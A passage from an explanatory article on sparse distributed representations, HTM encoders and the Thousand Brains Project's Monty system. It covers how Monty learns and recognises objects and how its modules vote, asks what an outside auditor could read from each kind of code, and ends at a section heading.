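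Merging too many codes, however, produces false matches. With 80 codes merged, about 80% of the bits are on, and roughly one random code in 10,000 has all its bits in the union. Merging also reduces the tolerance for noise. A random code shares about 13 of its 40 bits with a union of 20 codes, so a threshold of 20 shared bits would accept about one random code in 60, although the same threshold very rarely produces a false match with a single code.

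To find out which objects are in a union, an auditor has to test each entry in a codebook against the active bits. Suppose the codebook lists 10,000 objects and the column is considering 20. An auditor who requires all 40 bits of an entry to be active will find those 20 and almost certainly no others. One who accepts a match on half of them, to allow for noise, will also find about 160 objects that the column is not considering. These numbers follow from the formulas if the codes are random, but nobody seems to have tried this on a working column.

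Even without a codebook, the auditor can estimate from the number of active bits how many guesses the column still has open, but not what they are. One code has 40 bits on, a union of two has about 79, and a union of twenty has about 668. The auditor could also isolate a single object's code by comparing unions from different moments. If one union contains the mug and the jar, and a later one contains the mug and the jug, the bits common to both are almost exactly the mug's code, though the auditor still wouldn't know which object that code represents.

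### Codes whose bits carry meaning

Every bit means something in some SDRs but not in all of them, although introductions to HTM often make the claim about SDRs in general. *Sparse Distributed Representations (SDRs)*, an explainer on Numenta's forum, contrasts SDRs with dense codes on this point and adds that two codes with the same bit on are alike in what that bit means.

This is clearly true of the simplest *encoders*, the programs that turn raw data into SDRs. *Encoding Data for HTM Systems* (Purdy, 2016) gives the example of outdoor temperatures between 0 and 100°F. The encoder divides the range into 100 one-degree steps and uses 120 bits, turning on 21 consecutive bits for each temperature. The run starts at bit 72 for 72°F and at bit 73 for 73°F. These two temperatures share 20 bits, 72 and 82°F share 11, and 72 and 95°F share none. The overlap therefore measures how close two temperatures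 are, and each bit corresponds to a range 21 degrees wide.

An auditor who had only a collection of these codes could arrange them in a line by placing the codes with the most overlap next to each other, and infer that the system measures some quantity that varies continuously. But the auditor couldn't tell from the codes that the quantity is temperature, or which end of the line is hot. For that the auditor needs the codebook, which here is a short rule.

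Purdy also describes an encoder for values without a fixed range. It chooses each bit with a hash function, a rule that scatters its outputs as if at random. Neighbouring values still share most of their bits, but every bit now belongs to many unrelated values, so a value can be identified from all its active bits together but not from one. The slogan that every bit has meaning is therefore too strong even for Numenta's own encoders, since this one puts the meaning in the overlap between codes rather than in single bits.

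In the full HTM system, a *spatial pooler* converts the encoder's output into a second code with a fixed share of active bits (*Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory*, 2025). Each bit of the second code has its own connections to the first, which start out random and change with learning. The bits with the most connections to active bits in the first code switch on. To find out what one of these bits responds to, an auditor would have to read its connections, and read them again after further learning.

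*Semantic Folding Theory And its Application in Semantic Fingerprinting* (De Sousa Webber, 2015) describes semantic folding, which applies the idea of meaningful bits to words. A program cuts a large body of text, such as Wikipedia, into snippets and arranges them on a grid of 128 by 128 positions, with snippets on similar topics close together. Each word gets a code of 16,384 bits, one for each position, and a bit is on if the word occurs in the text at that position. "Dog" shares many bits with "cat" and far fewer with "truck."

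These codes make it easy to separate a word's meanings. The code for "apple" overlaps most with the code for "computer". If a program switches off the bits they share, the remaining bits best match "fruit". Repeating the step gives "records", from the record label. Removing the bits of "Porsche" from "jaguar" leaves the bits for the big cat. A reader can also look up the snippets at any single bit's position and see what they are about.

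De Sousa Webber argues that a dense code needs a dictionary to connect each pattern with its meaning, and that semantic folding avoids this because the meaning is in the bits. An auditor would still need the map of snippets as a codebook. This is better than a dictionary because it has only 16,384 entries for an English vocabulary of more than 850,000 terms, and it would let the auditor interpret a code that nobody has listed.

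The meanings depend on how the map is built. With very short snippets, "Socrates" resembles "Plato", and with longer ones it resembles "philosophy" and "truth". A map built from medical papers would give different codes from one built from Wikipedia. Overlap can also mislead when one word is much more common than the other, because a rare word has few bits to share.

### Codes that are arbitrary names

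A simulated column uses a different kind of code for a whole object. In their 2017 simulations, Hawkins and colleagues picked the cells for this code at random for each new object, so the mug's code is arbitrary. It shares no more bits with the code for a cup than with the code for a bicycle, and none of its bits corresponds to the handle.

Random names help the system because the tiny error rates calculated above apply to them in full. *Creating Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for a general AI architecture, lists encoders that give similar data overlapping codes but requires random codes for symbols. In that design, two symbols are similar if they are close together in a network of links. An auditor would have to look for similarity in the connections, just as they would for the shape of the mug in a cortical column.

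The Thousand Brains Project's glossary, as quoted in the forum thread *Must the SDR be a binary vector?*, requires an SDR to be mostly zeros and its overlap with other SDRs to capture similarity. Codes assigned at random as names meet only the first condition, so when a document says that a system "uses SDRs", an auditor has to ask how the system assigns them.

What an auditor could read from each kind of code, judging from how the codes work, is as follows.

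| Kind of code | Without a codebook | With a codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Each bit tied to a range of values or a group of texts | Which things are alike, and sometimes the order they come in | The meaning of each bit, and so of patterns nobody has listed |
| Bits chosen by hashing a value | Which values are close together | The value, from the whole pattern but not from one bit |
| Random names | Whether the same thing has come back, and roughly how many guesses are open | The identity of everything on the list, and nothing about things missing from it |

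The codebook for random names also has to be longer. An auditor could build one by showing the system known objects and recording which bits switch on, but would have to do this for every object in every column, because each column assigns names independently. If the system had learned an object that the auditor never showed it, the auditor would see only an unfamiliar pattern.

### One input in many contexts

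Even when an auditor knows what a group of cells responds to, the meaning of a single cell may depend on earlier inputs. Hawkins and Ahmad (2016), in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, explain this with two sequences, ABCD and XBCY. After receiving B and C, a network should predict D if the sequence began with A, and Y if it began with X, so it needs a different code for C in each sequence.

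The solution uses mini-columns as the object-learning columns do, but with the preceding inputs in place of the finger's location. The input C always activates the same 40 mini-columns. If the network predicted C, one cell fires in each of them, and the set of 40 cells that fires after A and B is different from the set that fires after X and B. If the network did not predict C, every cell in those mini-columns fires.

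With 32 cells in each mini-column, a network can represent the same C in 32⁴⁰ ways, or about 10⁶⁰. The practical limit is the number of transitions between successive inputs that the cells can store, which Hawkins and Ahmad estimate at 320,000 for a network of typical size.

They tested the idea on a stream that mixed random elements with repeated sequences of six elements, so no method could predict more than half of the elements. The network reached this maximum after about 2,500 elements, while a version with one cell per mini-column, which can't represent context, reached only about 33%. Switching off up to 40% of the cells made almost no difference. *A New Implementation of NeoSLAM and a Comparative Evaluation with RatSLAM* (2026) describes a use in robot navigation, where each mini-column represents a visual feature and its cells distinguish the contexts in which the robot sees it.

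An auditor can identify the input as C from the layer's active mini-columns, which are the same in any context, and can identify the context from the active cells within them. If the network picks cells at random, two contexts will share only one or two of the 40 cells, so an auditor who compared only the cells might conclude that the two inputs are unrelated. The number of active cells also shows whether the network predicted the input, because an unpredicted input activates 32 times as many.

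An auditor can learn much less from a single active cell. Hawkins and Ahmad estimate that a neuron with 6,000 synapses can recognise about 300 different patterns, using 20 synapses for each. Each pattern could be a context that primes the cell to fire. An auditor who saw one cell fire and knew its mini-column could say that C might be present, but would need to see the other active cells to tell which context applied.

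*Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) proposes a version of the Thousand Brains architecture in which the order in which cells fire within a short burst also carries information, such as which feature the sensor detected first. HTM does not use this order when it compares codes by overlap. In the proposed architecture, a record of which bits were on would be incomplete without the times they switched on.

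### Object names that show similarity

In 2024 the Thousand Brains Project tried to give Monty object codes that are more informative than random names. Ramy Mounir developed the method during an internship and presented it in a video that the project posted to its forum as *2024/08 - Encoding Object Similarity in SDRs* (2024). The method was meant to help Monty with objects made of other objects. For example, a module that has learned a laid dinner table should still recognise it when someone replaces the fork with a different one. To do this, the module needs information about how alike the two forks are.

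The method takes its measure of similarity from Monty's normal operation. While a learning module senses a fork, it keeps a running score, called evidence, for every object in its memory. The knife's score stays fairly close to the fork's and the mug's falls behind. The Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence as a Similarity Measure* describes how the software turns these differences into codes of 2,048 bits with 41 on:

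1. It converts the gap between each object's best score and the fork's into a target overlap. In the documentation's example, a gap of zero means that all 41 bits should be shared and a gap of eight means none, so a gap of two would mean about 31.
2. It gives every object a random list of 2,048 numbers and switches on the bits with the 41 highest.
3. It compares the actual overlaps with the targets. If two objects share too few bits it moves their lists of numbers closer together, and if they share too many it moves them apart. It repeats this until the overlaps are about right.

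Forum member blimpyway doubted that this would work for thousands of objects, and pointed out that a child learns objects a few at a time and needs the old codes to stay recognisable. Mounir replied that the method had handled thousands of artificial objects without trouble. When new objects arrived in stages, errors rose briefly and then fell. A setting controls how far existing codes may change. He had not yet tested the harder case in which Monty learns and recognises objects in the same episode.

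Blimpyway also asked why anyone should aim for a particular overlap, and whether a cup has a single SDR. Mounir answered that similarity here means interchangeability, or whether one object could replace another in a scene and leave the scene recognisable. But he said the team was still unsure whether overlaps can encode similarity meaningfully, and did not want to assign meanings to individual bits.

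These codes fall between the two kinds described above. An auditor without a codebook could see which objects are alike to this module and sort its memory into groups, which random names don't allow, but couldn't tell that one of the groups is cutlery. The auditor would also have to read the codes more exactly, because if a fork and a knife share 31 of 41 bits, a threshold of 20 shared bits can't distinguish them. And because the codes may shift as the module learns, a codebook made one month could contain errors the next. Purdy's guide warns against encoders that adapt for a similar reason, because what a system has learned about the old codes becomes obsolete. These consequences for auditing are inferences, as the project developed the codes for generalisation.

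The obvious next step would be to test whether the codes help a second module recognise composite objects. The Thousand Brains Project proposes such a test in *Send Similarity Encoding Object ID to Next Level & Test*. Monty would learn a table laid with modern cutlery, separately learn medieval cutlery, and then try to recognise a table laid with the medieval pieces.

When Tech_LingQi asked in *Any ongoing efforts of bring SDR to monty?* whether anyone was working on SDRs for Monty, Viviane Clay replied that the team was not, though it might in future. The team had tried SDRs, HTM and grid cells at the very beginning of Monty but run into obstacles, and had since found no task that required them. The software includes the similarity codes as an option, but the default version of Monty does not use them. Its modules store objects as features at Cartesian coordinates, which an auditor can read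 without decoding SDRs.

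## How does Monty learn and recognise objects, and how well?

Monty follows the theory's account of what a column does but uses ordinary geometry instead of neurons. A learning module records what its sensor detects at each place on an object and tracks the sensor's position by adding up its movements, as the theory says a column does.

### Sensors, learning modules and motors

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes Monty's three kinds of parts and reports the first measurements of how well the software works.

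A *sensor module* converts raw data from one small sensor into a standard message. In the experiments, each sensor is a simulated camera that records colour and depth in a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. The camera is zoomed in so that the patch covers only a small piece of an object's surface. The sensor module reduces the patch to a description of the point at its centre. The module can also withhold a message if little has changed since the last one.

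A *learning module* receives the messages, builds object models from them and uses the models to identify the object the sensor is on. The *motor system* moves the sensor. Sometimes it reacts directly to sensory data, for example by reversing a movement that took the sensor off the object. It can also carry out a goal state from a learning module, such as looking at where a handle should be.

The parts communicate through the Cortical Messaging Protocol (CMP). Leadholm and colleagues write a message at step *t* as

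φₜ = {sₜ, Rₜ, nₜ}

The location *s* of the sensed point is given by three coordinates measured from the body of the robot or simulated agent. *R* is the orientation of the surface at that point, which the sensor module computes from three directions at right angles to each other. One points straight out of the surface, and the other two run along it in the directions in which it bends most and least. On the side of a mug, the surface bends most around the mug and least from top to bottom. The last field, *n*, holds any other features, such as colour and how sharply the surface bends.

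Clay and colleagues' 2024 paper lists a few more fields in the software's messages, including a confidence between 0 and 1, the sender's name and type, and a flag for whether the receiver should use the message. Votes and goal states use the same format. A vote has object names and evidence scores in place of colours, and a goal state gives the pose the sensor should move to. Only the commands that drive particular motors are outside the protocol.

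Because the format is the same for every sense, a learning module could in principle take its input from touch, vision or another learning module. Leadholm and colleagues tested it only with simulated cameras, which they moved in two ways. The *distant agent* stays in one place and pivots, like an eye. The *surface agent* follows the object's surface at close range, like a finger, but also senses colour.

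### A model is a set of points

A learning module's model of a mug is a set of points

{(xᵢ, Rᵢ, nᵢ)}

where each point has a location *x* on the mug, the orientation *R* of the surface there, and other features *n*. The locations and orientations are in the mug's own reference frame. These models are explicit three-dimensional graphs, not SDRs. Clay and colleagues mention SDRs and grid cells only as something a later version might use.

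For their experiments, Leadholm and colleagues told Monty which object it was looking at and how the object was turned. If *Q* is the object's rotation and the sensor moves by *v* relative to the body, the module converts the movement into the object's coordinates and adds it to the current location:

x ← x + Q⁻¹v

When a mug is lying on its side, for example, a movement to the right may be a movement towards the rim. The module converts the sensed orientation in the same way and saves it with the location and features as a new point. It can place the first point anywhere, since only the distances and directions between points matter.

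Saving a point takes a single step. Leadholm and colleagues call this the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning, because it links the features and the location that are active at the same moment. To keep the models small, the module skips points nearly identical to ones it has already saved. Monty learned each object from 14 angles, one for each face and corner of a cube. Its models of all 77 objects in the test set contained about 4 million numbers, or roughly 52,000 per object.

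Monty can also learn without labels. The module first tries to recognise the object and its rotation. If it succeeds, it can add the new points to the existing model, and if nothing in memory fits, it starts a new one. A recognition mistake would add points to the wrong model, such as a jug's spout to the model of a mug. Leadholm and colleagues did not test this kind of learning, so their results don't show how often such mistakes occur.

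### How a module recognises an object

To recognise an object, a learning module keeps a large set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis combines an object, a rotation *Q*, a location *x* on the object, and an evidence score *e*. Robots use a similar method, called a particle filter, to locate themselves on a map. They keep many possible positions and compare their sensor readings with those expected at each one. In Monty, the object corresponds to the map, and the point the sensor is touching or aimed at corresponds to the robot's position.

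The Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence Based Learning Module*, part of the software's documentation, explains the procedure in detail.

1. **Start.** The module treats every stored point on every known object as a possible location. For each one, it calculates the rotation that would make the stored surface orientation *Rᵢ* match the sensed orientation *R*, which is Q = R Rᵢ⁻¹. There are usually two solutions, because the direction in which a surface bends most is a line without an arrowhead. On a flat surface or a sphere many rotations fit, so the module samples several. It then gives each hypothesis up to 1 point of evidence if features such as colour match.
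2. **Move.** The sensor moves by *v*, and each hypothesis shifts its location by Q⁻¹v. Hypotheses with different rotations therefore move in different directions across the model.
3. **Look up.** The module searches for stored points near each new location. It searches further along the surface than away from it, especially where the surface is flat.
4. **Update.** The module adds the result of the comparison to the old score, e ← e + p + f. The shape score *p* runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how well the surface orientations agree. If the model has no point near the predicted location, *p* is −1. The feature score *f* runs from 0 to 1. A step can therefore change the evidence by anything from −1 to +2. When there are several stored points nearby, the best match counts.
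5. **Stop or continue.** The module stops when the best hypothesis leads all others by a threshold θ. Otherwise the sensor moves again.

Features such as colour can add evidence but not subtract it, because someone who has learned a red mug should still recognise a blue one. The documentation acknowledges that this only partly works. The module compares scores with each other, so a hypothesis that gets no points for colour still falls behind one that gets some.

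In the documentation, θ is a percentage of the best score. If θ is 20% and the best score is 50, every hypothesis above 40 still counts as possible. A rival that gains 90% as much evidence as the leader at every step will therefore never drop out, however long the sensor explores. Rivals often persist like this when the object is symmetric, since a plain bowl looks the same from every side. Monty therefore also stops when all the remaining hypotheses are about the same object and the set of possible rotations hardly changes for several steps (five in the experiments). The module then reports that the object is symmetric and that these rotations are equivalent.

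An episode can also end without a match. If no known object has a positive score, the module classifies the object as new and creates a model for it. If the sensor reaches a maximum number of steps, such as 500, Monty outputs its current best hypothesis.

### Three observations of a red and blue cylinder

The documentation's example is a cylinder, partly red and partly blue. The documentation shows evidence as shades of colour, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the cylinder stands upright, with one half of its curved side red and the other half blue. The sensor starts on the red half, midway up and a short distance to the left of the blue half. It detects a red, curved surface. It moves up and detects the same, then moves right and detects a blue, curved surface.

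In this example, colour and curvature are worth half a point each, so a perfect match earns 1 point at the start and 2 points after each movement. Four of the many hypotheses would develop as follows.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After moving up | After moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, on red, blue to the right (correct) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Same place, but the cylinder is upside down | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
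| Upright, on blue, red to the right | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Upright, on red, just below the top edge | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

If the cylinder were upside down, moving right would take the sensor further into the red half. The sensor detects blue, so this hypothesis does not gain the half point for colour. The hypothesis that starts on blue predicts the wrong colour every time but still reaches 3.5, because the shape always fits and a wrong colour subtracts nothing. The hypothesis that starts just below the top edge puts the sensor in empty space after the first movement and loses a point at each step.

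With a threshold of 20%, all hypotheses above 4.0 points remain possible, so the module can't yet rule out that the cylinder is upside down. If it had also learned an all-red cylinder of the same size, that object would have 4.5 points too.

One more hypothesis ties with the correct one at 5.0. In it, the cylinder is upside down and the sensor is near the other border between red and blue. A cylinder with these colours looks the same after half a turn about a horizontal axis through the middle of its red half, so further exploring could not distinguish the two hypotheses. Monty would eventually stop and report both rotations as equivalent.

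The simulated cortical column ruled out the jar as soon as the finger met a handle. Monty instead lowers a hypothesis's score step by step, so one bad reading rarely eliminates the right answer. A module's belief at any moment is therefore a ranked list of hypotheses, but an auditor can't read the scores as probabilities. Scores of 5.0 and 4.5 don't give the odds of one hypothesis over the other, and a score of 50 may only mean that the sensor has taken many steps.

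### Seventy-seven household objects

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on the YCB set, a standard collection of 77 household objects such as mugs, cutlery and food boxes. A simulator showed Monty one object at a time. In the main test, Monty had one learning module and the eye-like agent, and had to name the object and report its rotation. It could use its models to jump to a viewpoint that would distinguish between its best hypotheses.

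| Condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Same rotations as in learning, no noise | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise affected every important input. It shifted the sensed locations with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, tilted the surface directions by about 2 degrees, and changed the colours and curvatures. Monty had learned without noise. Each object was tested in 14 new, random rotations. Monty can handle these because it calculates the possible rotations from the first observation instead of choosing from a list of known ones.

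Leadholm and colleagues take the last row as evidence that Monty relies mainly on the overall shape of objects. This is fair, as its 73.1% accuracy is far above the 1.3% expected from guessing, and people would also struggle to tell many of these objects apart without colours or labels. But colour matters too, because the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 11.9% to 26.9%, when colour became useless.

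The scores themselves give better evidence about shape. Leadholm and colleagues showed Monty ten of the objects and compared how much evidence each one produced for the others. The objects fell into groups a person would call cutlery, boxes and cups. Three cups without handles were closer to each other than to the mug, and a yellow cup was far from a yellow box of sugar.

The rotation errors may understate the errors in practice, because they include only the objects that Monty named correctly. For a symmetric object, they also measure the distance to the nearest of the rotations that Monty reported as equivalent, so a system could lower its error by calling every object symmetric. To check whether the reported symmetries were real, Leadholm and colleagues turned the learned models by the supposedly equivalent rotations and measured how far apart the points were. The models nearly coincided,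 but they did not after random rotations. The errors are also reported as medians, which can hide a minority of large errors.

Monty also performed well with a surface agent, which moves its sensor over an object as a finger would. Guided only by a built-in tendency to follow edges and other curved features, this agent identified 95.6% of the objects in a median of 30 steps, despite noise and new rotations. With movements based on the learned models, it identified 96.4% in 28 steps. When several modules vote, Monty needs fewer steps and is about as accurate.

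### Monty against vision transformers

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with *vision transformers*, neural networks that divide an image into patches and learn how to combine their information. Training adjusts all of a transformer's weights a little at a time, over many images. One of the transformers had trained on 14 million photographs before it received images of the household objects, and another had no earlier training. Both received images with depth, taken from the same angles as Monty's views.

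Monty learned from very few examples. After one view of each object, it identified about 50% of them at new rotations, and after eight views it identified 88%. The transformer trained from scratch identified about 30% with one view of each object, after going through the images 75 times. When it trained on each image only once, as Monty did, it never did much better than chance. The pre-trained transformer learned to identify objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at estimating their rotation.

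Monty's own estimates of rotation were not good in this test either. After eight views, the average error was 46 degrees, which would be too much for a robot that had to grasp a handle. The error was partly because Monty was not allowed to look around the object, so it had to work from whichever side was in view.

Another test presented the objects one at a time and checked after each whether the system could still recognise all the earlier ones. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly over the 77 objects, and mainly because similar objects became easier to confuse. Learning a spoon doesn't change the points Monty has stored for the mug. The pre-trained transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens because new training changes the weights that stored the old knowledge.

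This test is especially hard for a neural network because it introduces one object at a time. Researchers usually introduce several classes together so that the network can learn what distinguishes them. Leadholm and colleagues defend their approach by noting that animals often encounter one kind of thing at a time. However, they compared Monty with an ordinary transformer, not one designed to resist forgetting. They also respond to the objection that Monty has an unfair advantage because its memory grows with each object. Even after learning all 77 objects, Monty uses 4 million numbers, far fewer than the transformer's 86 million.

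The largest difference was in the amount of computation. By the paper's estimate, Monty needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations to learn the objects than the pre-trained transformer. Nearly all of that gap comes from the transformer's pre-training, which went through 14 million photographs 90 times. Someone who downloads a pre-trained network doesn't have to repeat that training and can use the network for many other tasks. But Monty also needed several orders of magnitude fewer operations than the transformer trained from scratch, which was less accurate.

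Monty achieved higher accuracy for a given number of operations during recognition too, but it was not fast. In the forum thread *Possibility of Faster Recognition with Monty*, skj9865 asked for recognition on the YCB objects to be at least 10 to 20 times faster. The developers explained that Monty was research code in Python that they had not optimised for speed.

Some of the conditions favoured the transformers. Monty normally moves around an object, but for most of these comparisons it had to stay in one place, and it couldn't use its models to choose where to look. The transformers saw the whole visible side of the object at once. Leadholm and colleagues also put considerable effort into tuning the transformers' settings, but kept Monty's thresholds the same throughout.

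Other conditions favoured Monty. The simulator gives exact depths and positions, and these comparisons included no noise. Monty's programmers built the geometry of rotation into it, whereas a transformer has to learn from examples what a turned object looks like. The transformers were also trained without data augmentation, a common technique that adds altered copies of each image and helps most when there are few images. Leadholm and colleagues did not compare Monty with networks designed specifically to estimate an object's pose, such as DenseFusion, which they cite when discussing symmetry.

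The results support the claim that a system with the right geometry built in can learn rigid objects from much less data, and with much less computing, than a general-purpose network. They don't show how Monty would do where that geometry is less useful, for example with a crumpled shirt or a page of text. In *Major Milestone Alert*, a forum post about the paper, the Thousand Brains Project team announced that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". The paper is more careful, and says that its main purpose is not to prove Monty superior to all other learning systems.

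### Limits of the current algorithm

All these experiments used one rigid object at a time against an empty background. Several features of Monty's algorithm make it hard to extend to more complex scenes.

The computation needed for recognition grows in proportion to the number of models, because Monty starts by treating every stored point on every known object as a hypothesis. With 1,000 objects of similar detail, a module would need about 13 times as much computation as with 77. Leadholm and colleagues expect later versions to merge similar models and to build complicated objects out of simpler ones the system already knows. Both changes would also matter to an auditor, because one model would then be used for several objects.

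The module also depends too much on its first observation. The Thousand Brains Project's *Less Dependency on First Observation* explains that the module calculates all its rotations from that one reading, so noise in it affects every hypothesis for the rest of the episode. These hypotheses also assume one object in one position, so they may all be wrong if the sensor slides from a mug onto a spoon or the object turns.

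The Thousand Brains Project's *Dynamic Adjustment of Hypothesis Space Size* notes a related problem. The module keeps unlikely hypotheses in memory until the episode ends, although it can skip updating those that have fallen far behind. The plan is to delete the hopeless ones and sample new ones from recent observations. The team seems to have done at least part of this, because the project's *Sample Offspring Hypotheses* describes Monty as already sampling new hypotheses from what the sensor detects. It proposes also sampling some close to the current leading hypotheses, so the module can refine a nearly correct pose.

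The Thousand Brains Project's *Improve Bounded Evidence Performance* points out, however, that new hypotheses are at a disadvantage because evidence accumulates without limit. Suppose a module senses a mug perfectly for 50 steps, which gives the best hypothesis 99 points, and the sensor then moves to a spoon. Even if the mug hypothesis loses a point at every step and a new spoon hypothesis gains two, the spoon needs about 33 steps to catch up. Until then, an auditor who read only the top hypothesis would find a confident belief in a mug that the module is no longer sensing. The module can instead give old and new evidence weights that add up to 1, which keeps the score between −1 and 2, but it then gradually forgets what it sensed earlier. The team is looking for a way to prevent this forgetting.

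Monty has had little independent testing so far. One user tried it on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and asked about the weak results in the thread *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*. Recognition still varied considerably after the user corrected some settings with help from Viviane Clay. The results of this informal trial might reflect the set-up more than the algorithm, but they suggest that flat pen strokes, which have little three-dimensional shape, are harder for Monty than mugs.

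### Parts, behaviours and work in 2026

According to the theory, columns can represent composite objects, which are made of other objects, such as a mug with a logo. In *Help with space and poses*, Scott, a project researcher, confirmed that Monty was for now aimed at recognising objects and their poses, and that the team was still developing theory and code for composite objects and for *object behaviours*, the ways in which objects move or change, such as a stapler opening and closing.

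Composite objects also require a different test, because modules can't all be checked against a single label. If one module's sensor is on a mug's logo and another's is on the handle, "logo" and "mug" can both be correct answers. Niels Leadholm discussed how to score such cases in *Modeling and Evaluating Compositional Object Representations*, a recorded Thousand Brains Project meeting from September 2025. The team considered Omniglot, whose characters consist of separate strokes, and a set of objects it would generate itself.

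By December 2025, the Thousand Brains Project's account of its own history, *The Legend of Monty* (2025), included composite models, a robot hackathon and work on ultrasound. In the project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins set three goals for the following year: a larger community, an easier platform and more capabilities. In March 2026 the project presented "burst sampling" as a way to handle scenes with several objects, which a fixed set of hypotheses handles worst. It also demonstrated a connection to MuJoCo, a physics simulator that robotics researchers often use.

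Monty is still a small research system compared with the leading AI models. Those models hold conversations, write software and interpret photographs of cluttered scenes, while the published results for Monty cover identifying 77 objects and their rotations. Its readable format has therefore worked for a narrow task, and nobody knows yet whether it could represent knowledge of people, language or plans. Leadholm and colleagues have more specialised applications in mind, such as controlling agricultural pests, maintaining renewable energy equipment, and medical ultrasound in places with few resources. Ultrasound suits Monty's design because a probe, like a fingertip, senses only a small region at a time and someone has to move it to find out what is there. The project presented ultrasound as a real-world challenge for Monty in April 2026.

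## How do columns vote, and can an outsider follow the vote?

Most of Monty's published results use a single learning module, which may have to move its sensor dozens of times to identify an object. Voting is meant to shorten this search by letting modules share their hypotheses. An auditor could record these exchanges without looking inside any module, so they are an obvious place to start.

### Linking object codes across columns

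In the neural version of the theory, layer 3 of each column holds a stable code for the object, and long-range connections join it to layer 3 of other columns. When two fingers explore a mug together, Hebbian learning links the codes in the two fingers' columns. Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose that the same kind of link forms between columns for different senses. The linked codes don't need to be similar, because only the learned connections relate them.

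In the earlier example, the index finger's input fits a mug or a jar, and the thumb's fits a mug or a jug. The mug cells in each finger's column receive extra input from the mug cells in the other column. As Hawkins and colleagues explained in 2017, this input acts like the location signal in layer 4. It makes the mug cells fire before the jar or jug cells in the same column and suppress them. A column combines its own successive touches similarly, because the cells that were active after the last touch support each other during the next one.

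In the 2017 simulation in which a single column needed 11 touches to identify an object, three connected columns identified the same object in four touches each. They made 12 touches in total, so in this run they gathered about as much information as the single column had, but in parallel.

Hawkins and colleagues also trained larger networks on 100 objects, with every column connected to every other. As they added columns, the average number of touches needed to recognize an object fell quickly and eventually reached one, even though the objects shared many features. The networks performed close to an ideal observer that senses the same number of features at once. Extra columns only slightly raised the number of objects the network could learn, and each one helped less than the one before. Learning an object still required several touches, regardless of the number of columns.

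Hawkins writes in *A Thousand Brains* that voting works well even if the axons reach only "a small, randomly chosen subset of other columns" (quoted by markNZed in *Paper referenced in A Thousand Brains*). Sparser connections would save a lot of wiring, but information could then pass through several columns before reaching its destination, and an auditor would have to follow it through all of them.

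### From object names to poses

This kind of neural vote carries only the object's identity. In Monty's first version of voting, the votes likewise carried only object names. In the forum thread *Trying to understand voting process*, Viviane Clay explains that this made voting very brittle with noise, because modules couldn't build up different amounts of evidence for different hypotheses. The votes also left out pose, so two modules that both sensed parts of a mug would support each other even if no single mug could have those parts in those places.

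In the current version, columns vote after every update of the evidence by sending whole hypotheses, including the rotation *Q*, the location *x* and the evidence score *e*. Leadholm and colleagues and the Thousand Brains Project's documentation describe the procedure.

1. **Scale.** The sender converts its scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

   ê = 2(e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min) − 1

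   This prevents a module that has made many observations from outweighing one that has made few.
2. **Select.** By default, the sender passes on only hypotheses with a scaled score above 0.8.
3. **Shift.** A hypothesis describes where the sender's sensor is on the object, but the receiver needs to know where its own sensor should be. If *d* is the displacement from the sender's sensed point to the receiver's, the vote moves to

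   x̂ = x + Q⁻¹d

   This is the calculation a module uses for its own movements, as if the sender's finger had jumped to the receiver's position.
4. **Add.** For each of its own hypotheses, the receiver looks for votes about the same object that have landed nearby. It averages them, giving closer votes more weight, and adds the average v̄ to its evidence:

   e ← e + v̄

Monty recalculates *d* at every step, so two sensors can vote while they move independently. Leadholm and colleagues leave voting between different senses to future work.

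The receiver compares locations, and the rotation only affects the location of each vote. A vote for an upright mug could therefore support the hypothesis that the mug is upside down, if both put the sensor at the same point. The Thousand Brains Project's *Generalize Voting to Associative Connections* refers to a separate plan for modules to vote on an object's pose.

Monty has no central module that counts the votes. In the forum thread, Ramy Mounir explains that collecting the votes in one place would not help the individual modules finish sooner. Each module receives votes as a summary of what the others have sensed, but still reaches its own conclusion.

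### Two fingers on a mug

A mug stands upright with its handle pointing right. It is 8 centimetres wide, and the handle sticks out another 3 centimetres. The left index finger touches the wall on the far left and the right touches the middle of the handle, so the right finger is 11 centimetres to the right of the left.

Each finger's module has three hypotheses with high scores. The lowest score among all its other hypotheses is −4, and a vote counts if it is within 1 centimetre of a hypothesis. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the documented rule.

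| Module | Hypothesis | Evidence | Scaled score | Where the vote lands | Evidence after voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left finger | Jar, on the wall | 6.0 | 1.0 | 3 cm outside the jar | 6.0 |
| Left finger | Mug with handle to the right, on the wall opposite the handle | 5.5 | 0.9 | On the middle of the handle | 6.4 |
| Left finger | Mug with handle at the back, on the wall | 5.5 | 0.9 | 3 cm outside the mug | 5.5 |
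| Right finger | Jug, on the handle | 6.0 | 1.0 | On the jug's wall | 6.0 |
| Right finger | Mug with handle to the right, on the middle of the handle | 5.5 | 0.9 | On the wall opposite the handle | 6.4 |
| Right finger | Mug with handle to the right, near the top of the handle | 5.5 | 0.9 | On the wall, 2 cm too high | 5.5 |

Before the exchange, the left module's best guess is a jar and the right module's is a jug. Afterwards both favour the mug, although neither finger has moved. Each module also sends the other a vote for its own first guess, but that vote only supports a hypothesis that is far behind in the receiving module.

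The right module has two hypotheses about a mug in the same rotation. Only one of them gains from the vote, because the modules have to agree on where the object is as well as what it is.

The modules can't stop yet. If the threshold is 20% of the best score, all six hypotheses in the table still count as possible because they score above 5.1. But the modules vote again at the next step, and the correct pair will support each other again.

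### More modules, fewer steps

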